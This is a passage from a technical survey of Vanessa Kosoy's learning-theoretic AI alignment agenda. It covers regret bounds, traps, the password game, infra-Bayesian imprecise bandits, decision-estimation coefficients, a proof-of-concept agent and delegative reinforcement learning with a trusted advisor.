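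Kosoy treats the two difficulties with traps as separate problems. Unlimited computing power would solve the switches example but not HeavenHell. One approach to the planning problem is to look for the best approximation possible in polynomial time. For both problems, an agent could start with actions already known to be safe. Exploring these may show that other actions are safe too, and the agent would then have to match only the best policy it can reach this way. However, an agent with a rich prior can rarely be sure that a new action is safe. Kosoy has also studied agents that hand control to a trusted advisor when they are unsure.

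### The password game

Without traps, one might hope for a regret bound of order

K^α · D^β · T^δ, with δ < 1,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment and D is its diameter. Since K measures how much there is to learn, an agent should learn simple environments quickly. Kosoy shows with an example that no such bound is possible.

An agent types binary digits into a terminal. After 40 digits, the terminal unlocks if they match the password and otherwise clears the entry. While the terminal is unlocked, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step and can return to the start at any time. All other states give a reward of 0. The environment has no traps, because the agent can always try again.

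The description is short, at about 40 bits for the password plus a few simple rules. The diameter is small too. The longest trip starts after a wrong first digit, when the agent has to type 39 more digits to clear the entry and then the 40 correct ones, which makes 79 steps. (Kosoy gives the diameter as the length of the password, 40 in this case, which is the distance from an empty entry. The difference doesn't affect the argument.)

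But there are 2⁴⁰ possible passwords, or about 1.1 trillion. If the password is random, the agent needs about 5.5 × 10¹¹ attempts on average. Each attempt takes 40 steps, for a total of 2.2 × 10¹³ steps. At a million digits per second, the agent would go more than eight months without reward, while an agent that knew the password would start earning after 40 steps.

Suppose the exponents in the hoped-for bound are all 1/2. The bound on regret after 10¹³ steps is then √(40 · 79 · 10¹³), or about 1.8 × 10⁸. By then the agent has tried at most 2.5 × 10¹¹ passwords, so the chance that it has found the right one is at most 23%. Its expected regret is at least 7.7 × 10¹², more than 40,000 times the bound. With other exponents or a larger constant, the bound would still fail for long enough passwords, because each extra digit doubles the number of passwords but adds only one bit to K and two steps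 to D.

The password game is consistent with bounds that count states, because it has 2⁴⁰ states. It is also consistent with the first section's inequality, which divides Bayesian regret by the prior weight. Under a simplicity prior, this means multiplying by 2^K. The password game shows that no fixed power of K can replace this factor, so the factor is not merely a weakness of the proof.

### Separating structure from chance

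It seems unfair to penalize an agent for failing to guess a random password. Kosoy therefore proposes separating random information from what an agent could learn by reasoning.

Bayesian regret depends on how the uncertainty is divided into hypotheses. If each password is a separate hypothesis, the agent is compared with a policy chosen with the password known, and even the best agent has an average regret of about 2.2 × 10¹³ over a long enough period. If there is a single hypothesis, a terminal with a randomly chosen password, the comparison policy is chosen without the password, and the best agent has zero regret, even though it types the same digits and earns the same reward as in the first case.

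This freedom can be abused, so a useful guarantee needs a rule for what counts as chance. For example, one could describe HeavenHell and its mirror image as a single environment that tosses a coin at the start. The best agent would then have zero regret, even though it would still end up in hell half the time if the coin is fair.

Kosoy suggests using *sophistication*, a concept from algorithmic statistics. An object can be described by a program and an input to that program. Its sophistication is the length of the shortest program for which the combined length of program and input is close to the minimum possible. For the terminal, the program contains the rules and the input is the random password. If the password were the first 40 binary digits of π, the whole description would be short, and an agent that tried simple passwords first could find it quickly.

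Kosoy hopes for a regret bound with separate terms for structure and random information. The password game shows that the term for random bits must grow exponentially, but the term for structure might grow only polynomially. As of 2023, she had proposed such a theorem but not proved it.

### Worlds that the agent cannot simulate

An agent usually has to be able to simulate a hypothesis to plan well under it, so its hypotheses must be simpler than the agent itself. The real world contains the agent and much else, so it is not among these hypotheses, and realizability fails. The grain of truth problem from the previous section is the same difficulty with several agents.

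One answer is to accept a bound with a permanent loss:

Reg(π, μ, T) ≤ (a sublinear term) + c · d · T

Here d is the distance from the true environment μ to the nearest hypothesis, and c is a constant. If c · d is 0.001, the agent may keep losing 1,000 units of reward every million steps. Kosoy notes that Bayes-optimality doesn't seem to imply such a bound.

Simplicity priors may offer something stronger. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff's method learns to predict the regular part of a sequence even if the rest follows no computable rule. If every second bit is 0 and the others come from an uncomputable source, the method still learns to predict the zeros. The result concerns deterministic patterns, and Kosoy lists its extension to acting agents as an open problem. Infra-Bayesianism instead allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

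### Goals, viewpoints and recognising agents

The agenda's other three problems concern AIXI's design. The first is that AIXI's reward depends only on what it observes, but people also care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. One could replace the true number with its expected value given the agent's data, but this averages over different possible worlds. If the data leave two worlds equally likely, one with no cases and one with 100, the agent's estimate is 50 in both, and a guarantee about the estimate implies little about the number of sick people in either.

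The second problem is that AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis in terms of AIXI's own inputs and outputs. Physicists instead look for simple equations about particles and fields. Describing the same physics in terms of the light that reaches one person's retina would be very complicated. Kosoy calls AIXI's assumption of a special viewpoint *Cartesian privilege*.

The last problem is to recognise agents and their goals from their behaviour. Any policy is optimal for a goal that rewards following exactly that policy, so even a rock has a goal in this sense. Kosoy proposes a score that rises with how well a policy pursues a goal and falls with the complexity of that goal and the accompanying beliefs. The rock's contrived goal doesn't raise its score, because describing the goal takes as many bits as describing the rock's behaviour. The score roughly measures how many bits of a policy's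 description contribute to its agency.

### A frugal universal prior

To make learning feasible, Kosoy is looking for a *frugal universal prior*. It would favour simple hypotheses, as AIXI's prior does, but still be rich enough to include models of the real world. A computer should be able to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in polynomial time. If there are no traps, there should also be a polynomial-time learning algorithm with a good regret bound.

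AIXI's prior requires too much computation, because its hypotheses can be arbitrary programs, which may run for any length of time or never stop. Kosoy wants a more restricted language that builds large environments out of small parts. If the twenty objects from the earlier example don't interact, twenty tables with ten rows each can replace a table with 10²⁰ rows. One candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, has an operation for combining parts that don't interact and another for processes on different timescales. Computing the optimal policy takes time polynomial in the length of the description. In 2023, Kosoy still listed regret bounds for this language as future work.

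She also thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as those that train transformers, already serve as learning algorithms for a frugal universal prior. If so, a rigorous theory of what neural networks learn would be another way to find the prior. She still gives deep learning theory a lower priority because academic researchers already give it a lot of attention and because major breakthroughs might make AI systems more capable. She adds that the concern about capabilities may also apply to other parts of her agenda, and that alignment researchers can still reasonably work on deep learning if they are well placed and willing to withhold dangerous results.

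In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that deep reinforcement learning algorithms have vanishing Bayesian regret relative to some natural prior, but that nobody yet knows how to describe this prior or the rate of convergence. The prior must be natural because almost any computable policy can be Bayes-optimal under a dogmatic one. The claim therefore has little content until somebody specifies the prior and the rate.

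### Agents that experiment with programs

Kosoy proposes *metacognitive agents* for the planning problem with traps. Such an agent can act in the outside world, and it can also run any program it chooses and observe the output. It treats the results of computations as facts to learn and can use them to plan. In the example with the switches, it could study candidate plans before touching the first switch.

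The idea is that running a program is usually harmless, even in a world with traps, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by experiment and use them to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour. It might also improve its own learning algorithm this way. A search could still take longer than the time available, and Kosoy acknowledges that some programs can do harm, such as code that exploits a hardware flaw.

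A related theory is Scott Garrabrant's logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Kosoy objects that its guarantees are purely asymptotic, without especially useful rates of convergence. Logical induction learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which she considers "bound to be astronomically inefficient", whereas a metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run. She adds that it guarantees good beliefs but not success in reaching goals, doesn't account for computational complexity, and doesn't use what it learns to improve its own learning. Logical induction may still prove useful within her framework. In a later review of the agenda, she described an in-depth analysis of metacognitive agents as still pending, so her own proposal has not yet met the standard she sets for logical induction.

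### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy describes an alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, that the theory might eventually support. Its AI would consider hypotheses about which computations the universe is running and use the agency score to pick out those that are agents. It would identify the user as the agent in closest causal contact with it early on, for example someone who reads its terminal while it watches them through a camera. It would infer the user's goals from their behaviour before the AI had any influence, then choose the policy that best serves those goals on average over the hypotheses. Using only the user's past removes an incentive to change the user. The protocol is informal, and Kosoy regards the general theory as much better supported than this application. One serious difficulty was that a constraint in the underlying theory would make the AI ignore any harm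 a user sees in a computation being run, but she has since sketched a solution.

### The programme up to 2026

In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but less sure that it would do so in time. She wrote that most of the work remained to be done. In her later review, she called the search for a frugal compositional language "very much open".

Progress has been clearest on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves them for a generalized bandit problem, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a broader class of decisions. In June 2025 Kosoy announced a paper on ambiguous online learning, where a learner may give several possible answers instead of one. She had earlier described this project as a source of preliminary results for the compositional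 language.

The 2024 paper did not settle when an agent can run a low-regret algorithm efficiently or how to extend the results from bandits to reinforcement learning. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses the first question, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) addresses the second.

Kosoy's undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists her and Alex Appel as the whole team of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the group behind the programme. They had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, with money from the British research agency ARIA and several alignment funders. Their priorities were compositional learning, metacognitive agents and interactions between agents. Kosoy sought money to hire a third researcher, but the funding site lists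 the request as not funded, with nothing raised.

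## Infra-Bayesian regret bounds

A regret bound applies only to the environments in its hypothesis class. In some simple cases, an agent that learns a broad class fails completely just outside it. Infra-Bayesianism, part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, is meant to prevent this by using hypotheses that describe only some features of the world.

### Good inside the class, absurd outside it

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi describes an agent that sees a 0 or a 1 after every action. Suppose the agent knows that one of its two actions always earns a reward of 1 and the other always earns 0, whatever it sees. Every hypothesis in its class is a bandit, in which the observations after a given action are independent draws from a fixed distribution. One strange policy plays the worse action as long as the observations go 0,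 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switches to the better action forever once the pattern breaks.

In a bandit, the pattern soon breaks. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the agent plays the worse action twice on average. The average is at most about 2.2 in any bandit, so the policy's regret stays within that bound however long it runs. But if the observations keep alternating, the agent plays the worse action forever, and its regret after T rounds is T. Adding a little noise to the world doesn't prevent this, because the policy can allow some exceptions to the pattern and still do well in every bandit.

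A larger class of hypotheses has the same problem with other sequences. Suppose the agent considers every world with finitely many hidden states in which it can always get from any state to any other. This class is learnable and includes a world that produces the alternating sequence, so a policy that learns the class must handle that sequence. But the policy can still fail on the sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square above 1, such as 4, 9 or 25) and a 0 elsewhere. Every hypothesis in the class assigns a vanishingly small probability to a long stretch of this sequence, so failing on it adds almost nothing to the regret. Yet the sequence follows a simple rule, and a real process could produce it.

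Matolcsi concedes that the policy is contrived. A Bayes-optimal agent is harder to fool, but it can fail too. In his example, the observations spell out a Morse code message telling the agent that if it keeps taking the worse action until a certain round, a long run of good observations will follow. Under a suitable prior, such a message is likely only if it is true, so the agent obeys. The good observations never come, and a new message gives a later round. The agent can waste a fixed fraction of its life this way, even though its hypothesis class is learnable and none of the hypotheses contains a trap. This prior is also contrived, and Matolcsi is unsure whether a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's would prevent the failure.

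In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), Brittany Gelb gives an example using Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method that estimates the probability of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). The estimate converges to the right answer for a coin with a fixed bias. Suppose instead that the flips come in runs of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips, five of them heads, the rule gives heads a probability of 2/3, and then eight tails follow. The forecast leans the wrong way for about the first third of each run, and each run is twice as long as the one before.

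A reader of Gelb's post questioned whether a learner must be able to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis labels every graph with the size of its largest group of mutually connected points, and another with the size of its largest group of mutually unconnected points. Both numbers are hard to compute in general, but for a fully connected graph of n points the labels are n and 1, so the learner can tell which hypothesis is true from a single query. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a hypothesis class that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe.

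### Beliefs without exact probabilities

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses use imprecise beliefs, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions, also called credal sets. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in a set. It values each action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set. A convex set includes all mixtures of its members. Including them doesn't change the worst case, because the expected reward under a mixture lies between the expected rewards under its parts.

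*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* illustrates the idea with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn at random has that colour. People usually value either bet on the first urn more than either bet on the second. No probability of red in the second urn can explain this, because the expected payoffs of its two bets always add up to $100. If an imprecise belief puts the probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet on the second urn is worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the first urn.

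Randomizing can help an agent with imprecise beliefs. If it chooses the colour by tossing a coin, its expected payoff is $50 whatever the second urn contains. A Bayesian agent never gains from randomizing in a decision like this.

Gelb uses a betting game to show how imprecise beliefs can protect an agent. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks yes and no are equally likely answers to each of two unrelated questions. Omega, who is good at predicting both the true answers and Bob's, chooses which question to ask. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, so Bob expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one he gets wrong. Over all bets, Bob loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet.

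An agent whose imprecise belief covers every way Omega might choose the question declines to bet, because the worst case is negative. A Bayesian who suspected the trick would also decline, but Bob needs a specific model of Omega, who may be more complex than he is.

### Regret against the maximin value

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis M gives an imprecise belief M(a) for each action a. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution of outcomes always lies in M(a). Within this limit the distribution can change from round to round and depend on the whole history. Theorists treat these changes as the moves of an opponent, "nature", who tries to minimize the agent's reward. Two quantities define the benchmark:

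worst(a, M) = lowest expected reward of action a under any distribution in M(a)

maximin(M) = highest value of worst(a, M) over all actions a

The regret of a policy π under M is then

Reg(π, M, T) = T · maximin(M) − (lowest total reward π can expect in any environment consistent with M).

Suppose that arm A gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm B with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The worst-case probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, so the maximin value is 0.5, and an agent that always pulls B has zero regret. This holds even if A's probability is 0.9 in every round. Over 10,000 rounds the agent might then earn only 5,000, while always pulling A would have earned 9,000.

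The result changes if the class also contains the sharper hypothesis that A pays with probability 0.9. Both hypotheses are then true. A regret bound for the whole class must hold for both, so the agent has to earn close to 0.9 per round. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* points out that, in general, an agent with low regret on the whole class earns at least about the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses.

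With only two arms, older methods do better. Algorithms for adversarial bandits, where payoffs may change arbitrarily between rounds, have regret of order √(KT) compared with the best single arm in hindsight, where K is the number of arms and T the number of rounds. They would find arm A without any hypothesis about it. The maximin benchmark is useful when there are too many arms for these algorithms to work well, or when actions affect a state that carries over to the next step.

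In problems with states, competing with the best policy in hindsight can be infeasible. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove this for games in which two players' actions jointly determine the next state and the agent can't see its opponent's actions. Their example resembles the password game from the previous section. The agent must get H binary choices right, and the opponent randomizes the intermediate states, so only the final reward is informative. Over T episodes, every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order √(2^H · T) or T, whichever is smaller. With H = 40, regret can grow linearly for about a trillion episodes. Tian and colleagues therefore also use the maximin value as their benchmark.

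### Imprecise bandits

Kosoy's thesis on imprecise bandits uses the example of a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown, while the split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the expected total and the expected traffic on a crossing road, and leaves the split to nature. The reward is higher when drivers spend less time at red lights.

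An ordinary bandit model doesn't fit, because the split doesn't follow a fixed distribution. The usual adversarial methods don't fit either, because there are infinitely many settings and a slight change in one could abruptly change how people drive.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, extends the optimism of UCB to such problems. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and selects the one with the highest maximin value. Then it plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly, until the average outcome allows it to shrink the set substantially. If the hypothesis was too optimistic, the outcomes show this, and otherwise the reward is good enough. The regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the number of arms, but it grows with the square of the dimension of the hypothesis space and with a factor that depends on how the hypotheses intersect the space of possible outcomes.

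The proof requires hypotheses made of linear equations about expected outcomes, like the fixed total of trips. Kosoy notes that hypotheses that only put an inequality on the expected reward often lead to poor bounds. For example, suppose the arms are the points of a d-dimensional sphere, and each hypothesis guarantees a minimum reward that is 1 at one point and falls with distance from it. Nature can set the reward to 1 − ε everywhere except close to the true best point. Each pull rules out only the hypotheses near the chosen arm, so the number of pulls needed to find the best point grows like (1/ε)^(d/2). For ε = 0.01 and d = 20, this is 10²⁰. Meanwhile, the agent loses only 0.01 per round, but it cannot reduce that loss quickly.

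### Decision-estimation coefficients

Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper looks for a general test of which infra-Bayesian problems an agent can learn. It builds on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. The idea is that a good agent should always get either a high reward or useful information. Let M̄ be the agent's current belief about the results of its actions, and suppose it chooses its next action at random from a distribution p. One version of the coefficient is

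dec(ε) = min over p of max over M of { best(M) − E[reward(a, M)] },

where best(M) is the highest expected reward under M, and M ranges over the hypotheses with E[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε². Here D is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The coefficient is thus the largest regret that the agent could suffer under a hypothesis it can barely tell apart from its current belief.

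Suppose there are N doors, one of which hides a reward of 1, and the agent believes they are all empty. If it opens a door at random, the expected squared distance between its belief and each hypothesis is 1/N. When ε² is at least 1/N, the agent can't detect every hypothesis, and the coefficient is 1 − 1/N. When ε² is smaller, opening doors at random is informative enough, and the coefficient drops to zero. In the regret bounds, ε² shrinks roughly as 1/T, so the agent needs on the order of N rounds. The 40-digit password game corresponds to N = 2⁴⁰.

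For imprecise hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy replace the distance with a one-sided version. The belief that arm A pays with probability 0.7 is fully compatible with the hypothesis "between 0.4 and 0.9", because nature might choose 0.7. But the belief "between 0.4 and 0.9" is not compatible with the hypothesis "exactly 0.7". The distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ is therefore

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν),

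which is zero when Ψ lies inside Φ.

They also soften the cut-off at ε². A hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but with half its regret. Without this change, they could not prove any guarantee for true hypotheses that lie too far from the agent's belief. They call the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient.

Their algorithm chooses the distribution p that minimizes this regret, acts, updates its belief and discards hypotheses that have accumulated too much error. They prove that

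Reg ≤ 2T · dec(√(β/T)) + α + 2Tδ.

β limits the total squared error of the agent's beliefs relative to a true hypothesis, α limits how much they overestimate reward in total, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. For ordinary hypotheses, a small β already keeps α small, but for imprecise hypotheses both limits are necessary. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the actual reward is 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. Its prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but overestimates the reward by 0.1 in every round.

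### A prediction market for hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy's agent forms its beliefs with an algorithm that works like a prediction market, an idea partly from Garrabrant's logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the market's odds serve as the agent's forecast. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true hypothesis reliably makes money when the odds stray from that hypothesis's set of distributions. It can't win more than all the money in the market, so the odds can't stray too far for too long.

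For a finite class with |H| hypotheses, this gives β ≤ ln(2|H|/δ). With a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the total squared error is at most about 19, however long the agent runs. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards, which keeps α to order √T. For an infinite class, the algorithm can use a finite grid of hypotheses, each widened slightly to cover its neighbours.

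### What the bounds settle

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm has regret of at most order T^p for some p < 1. Their algorithm learns the problem if the fuzzy coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and an estimator exists for which α and β grow more slowly than T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, the problem is not learnable.

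The optimal rate is less certain. If the coefficient shrinks like √ε and the contribution from estimation is negligible, the upper bound on regret is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is of order √T. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, the upper bound is of order √T and the lower bound doesn't apply. For the linear imprecise bandits of Kosoy's thesis, the new method reduces the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from quadratic to linear, which makes the bound about a hundred times smaller when that dimension is 100.

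The paper also covers robust MDPs, in which each state and action comes with an imprecise belief about the next state and reward. Let an episode have H steps, and let there be S states, A actions and T episodes. Up to logarithms, the regret bounds are

- H · √(S³AT) for Appel and Kosoy's algorithm
- H² · (SAT²)^(1/3) for the earlier algorithm of Tian and colleagues.

The new bound grows more slowly with T, as √T instead of T^(2/3), but it contains S³, which makes it very large at first. Appel and Kosoy scale rewards so that the benchmark is at most 1 per episode, so the regret can never exceed T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound is therefore vacuous until T exceeds H²S³A. With one-step episodes and 4 actions, that is 4,000 episodes for 10 states and 4 × 10¹⁸ for a million states. The latter would take more than 120,000 years at a million episodes per second. Ten-step episodes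 multiply these numbers by 100.

Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, which adds one of the factors of H to their bound. With both bounds on the same scale, theirs becomes informative after H³SA episodes, and the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A. The table compares the two bounds for 10 states, 4 actions and one-step episodes, again without constants and logarithms.

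| Episodes | Largest possible regret | Appel and Kosoy | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 (vacuous) | 340 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 860 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 7,400 |
| 40 million | 40 million | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 2 million | 3.4 million |

These are upper bounds, so the table doesn't show which algorithm would do better in practice. Only Tian and colleagues' algorithm is computationally efficient. At each step it updates its estimate for the current state and shifts probability towards actions that have done well there. In June 2025, Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm could achieve √T regret with polynomial dependence on H, S and A.

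But S need not be the number of states in the real world. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, a tutorial on decision processes with imprecise beliefs, describes how an agent can merge detailed states into coarse ones and still have a guarantee for the full MDP. If an action succeeds with probability 0.7 in some of the merged states and 0.9 in others, the coarse hypothesis gives a range from 0.7 to 0.9. Having fewer states makes the regret bound smaller, but the wider ranges can also lower the maximin value against which regret is measured.

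### A first working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents a proof-of-concept implementation. The agent always picks the policy with the best worst-case value, so the experiments don't test Appel and Kosoy's algorithm. They also cover only stateless problems, where actions don't affect what the agent faces in later rounds.

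The agent represents its beliefs with pairs (λμ, b). Each pair gives a payoff f the value λ · E_μ[f] + b, where μ is a probability distribution, λ a scale factor and b a fixed amount. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent adds their expected value to b instead of discarding it. Without this adjustment, the agent might abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt, because the worst distribution before an observation may not be the worst one afterwards. If the agent has only one such pair, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. To check this, the researchers ran this version and an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits, and the two behaved identically.

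In another test, one arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities in every round. The second arm guarantees an average of 0.4, and the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls it, even if the first arm keeps paying more. This agent can lose at most 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while an agent that always pulls the first arm can lose 0.5. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain of one extreme case, and some of these priors favour the first arm. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

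The agent also plays a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. A second box always contains $1. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent makes the best choice at every accuracy. The agent is given the predictor's accuracy and the payoffs in advance, so it has nothing to learn.

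The most informative experiment involves a trap. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but assumes the worst case about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior over both. Some are greedy, which means they always choose the action with the highest expected reward, and others use Thompson sampling.

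| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, correct prior | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, expects 1% risky | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 | 1.5% |
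| 1% | Thompson sampling, correct prior | 1.6 | 1.5% |

The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. With these settings, each such pull lowers expected reward by 9.6, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically makes this mistake once in a risky world. In a safe world it pulls the worse arm almost every time, losing 0.4 in reward per round.

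A greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior does as well as the infra-Bayesian agent when most worlds are risky, and far better when most are safe. Even if the Bayesian agent lost the maximum of 960 in every risky world, its average regret when most worlds are safe would be only about 10. The infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage only over agents with a badly wrong prior, and the researchers state that its regret still grows linearly with time.

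### Failures that remain

Infra-Bayesianism rules out the failure in Matolcsi's first example. If the agent's hypotheses are imprecise bandits, one of them can let nature choose all the observations. Nature can then produce the alternating sequence and make the strange policy choose the worse action forever. The policy's regret under that hypothesis is linear, so it no longer counts as learning the hypothesis class.

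Matolcsi shows that the failure returns if observations also contribute to the loss. Suppose that each 1 adds 1 to the agent's loss, each 0 adds nothing, and the worse action adds 0.2. Nature can cause an average loss of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 per round by alternating the observations. But if nature can control the observations this way, it can also produce a 1 every round, for a loss of 1 per round. The worst case is therefore a 1 every round, which the strange policy handles correctly, so its regret stays low. If the real environment happens to alternate, the agent still incurs an avoidable loss of 0.2 per round.

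Partial hypotheses help more with the square-free sequence. An agent could use the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is a 0, which leaves the rest unspecified. In the worst case, the remaining two-thirds of the observations are all 1s, so the benchmark is a loss of 0.667 per round. The square-free sequence obeys this rule and has a 1 in about 60.8% of the rounds. A policy that plays the worse action on that sequence loses 0.608 + 0.2 = 0.808 per round, which exceeds the benchmark. A policy that learns this hypothesis therefore can't keep playing the worse action on the sequence, even though the hypothesis describes the sequence only in part. An ordinary finite-state hypothesis could not provide this protection, because it has to give probabilities for every observation.

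The remaining failures involve unexplained good luck. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. If none of its hypotheses explains why nature would allow this luck, the regret bound no longer rules out the agent touching the stove.

Kosoy replied that an agent might touch the stove to explore, which is necessary for learning. She added that people who experimented with chemicals may have looked foolish too, but their work led to fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already burned itself many times, and that a change in the weather shouldn't remove the guarantee. Kosoy conceded that the regret bound allows touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm such as UCB would do so only if it were worthwhile under some plausible hypothesis.

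She then looked for a stronger requirement. One idea was that the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the hypothesis. She withdrew it because two hypotheses can both be true, one more detailed than the other, without sharing an optimal policy. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it can never completely rule out some indirect benefit.

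Another proposed repair is a hypothesis under which the stove burns and everything else causes at most some average loss. Matolcsi objects that the average needs a time frame. If the time frame is fixed, an environment with ever longer runs of good and bad luck violates every such hypothesis. If it is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis depends on the discount rate, which can make the hypothesis class unlearnable. For example, an agent would have to spend half its life burning its hand to test whether the stove turns things to gold in the second half.

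Defenders of infra-Bayesianism argue that the worst-case rule is less pessimistic than it can seem, because the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. For example, one of the many hypotheses in the agent's prior might put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds. Once the agent has learned this limit, it can plan accordingly. In the trap experiment, by contrast, the agent could learn whether the world was safe only by risking the catastrophe, so it continued to assume the worst.

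How well this works depends on how much the hypotheses explain. Matolcsi thinks the theory improves on classical guarantees but probably needs a very broad class of detailed hypotheses to account for most of the good things that happen to an agent. He doubts that theorists can identify a class that is rich enough and still fits inside an agent smaller than its world, and he doubts that real AI systems resemble the ideal agent. Kosoy is more hopeful because she finds it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable, like the frugal universal prior she is looking for.

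## Agents that learn by asking a mentor for help

The infra-Bayesian regret bounds are for bandits and episodic problems, so they don't help an agent in HeavenHell, where the first step decides everything. That agent would only need to ask one question of someone who knows the way. Several researchers have developed learning guarantees for agents that can ask a mentor (a trusted person or policy) for help, and the hard part is deciding when to ask.

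### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent one extra action, delegation. When the agent delegates, an advisor picks an ordinary action on its behalf, and the agent sees the action and the resulting state. The advisor's action is assumed to have the same effect as if the agent had taken it. This assumption fits a person and a program that type into the same computer better than it fits a person and a robot arm.

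The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each describes an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and what the advisor would do in every state. The agent already knows the reward for each state. Kosoy assumes that one of the hypotheses is true and that the advisor is "ε-sane" under all of them. An ε-sane advisor never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and in every state it has a probability above ε of taking an action that is optimal for a patient agent.

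A sane advisor can still be mediocre. In a bandit, no action does lasting harm, so an advisor who picks arms at random is sane. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have linear regret, so the agent has to outperform its advisor to learn the class.

Kosoy's algorithm is Thompson sampling with a safety check. Before the agent takes the action that is best under its sampled hypothesis, it checks whether any hypothesis it hasn't discarded implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent delegates to the advisor. Otherwise it takes the action, because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. The agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor take the action before. It updates its beliefs after every step and permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. Without this rule, a hypothesis with a probability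 of one in a trillion could still force the agent to delegate.

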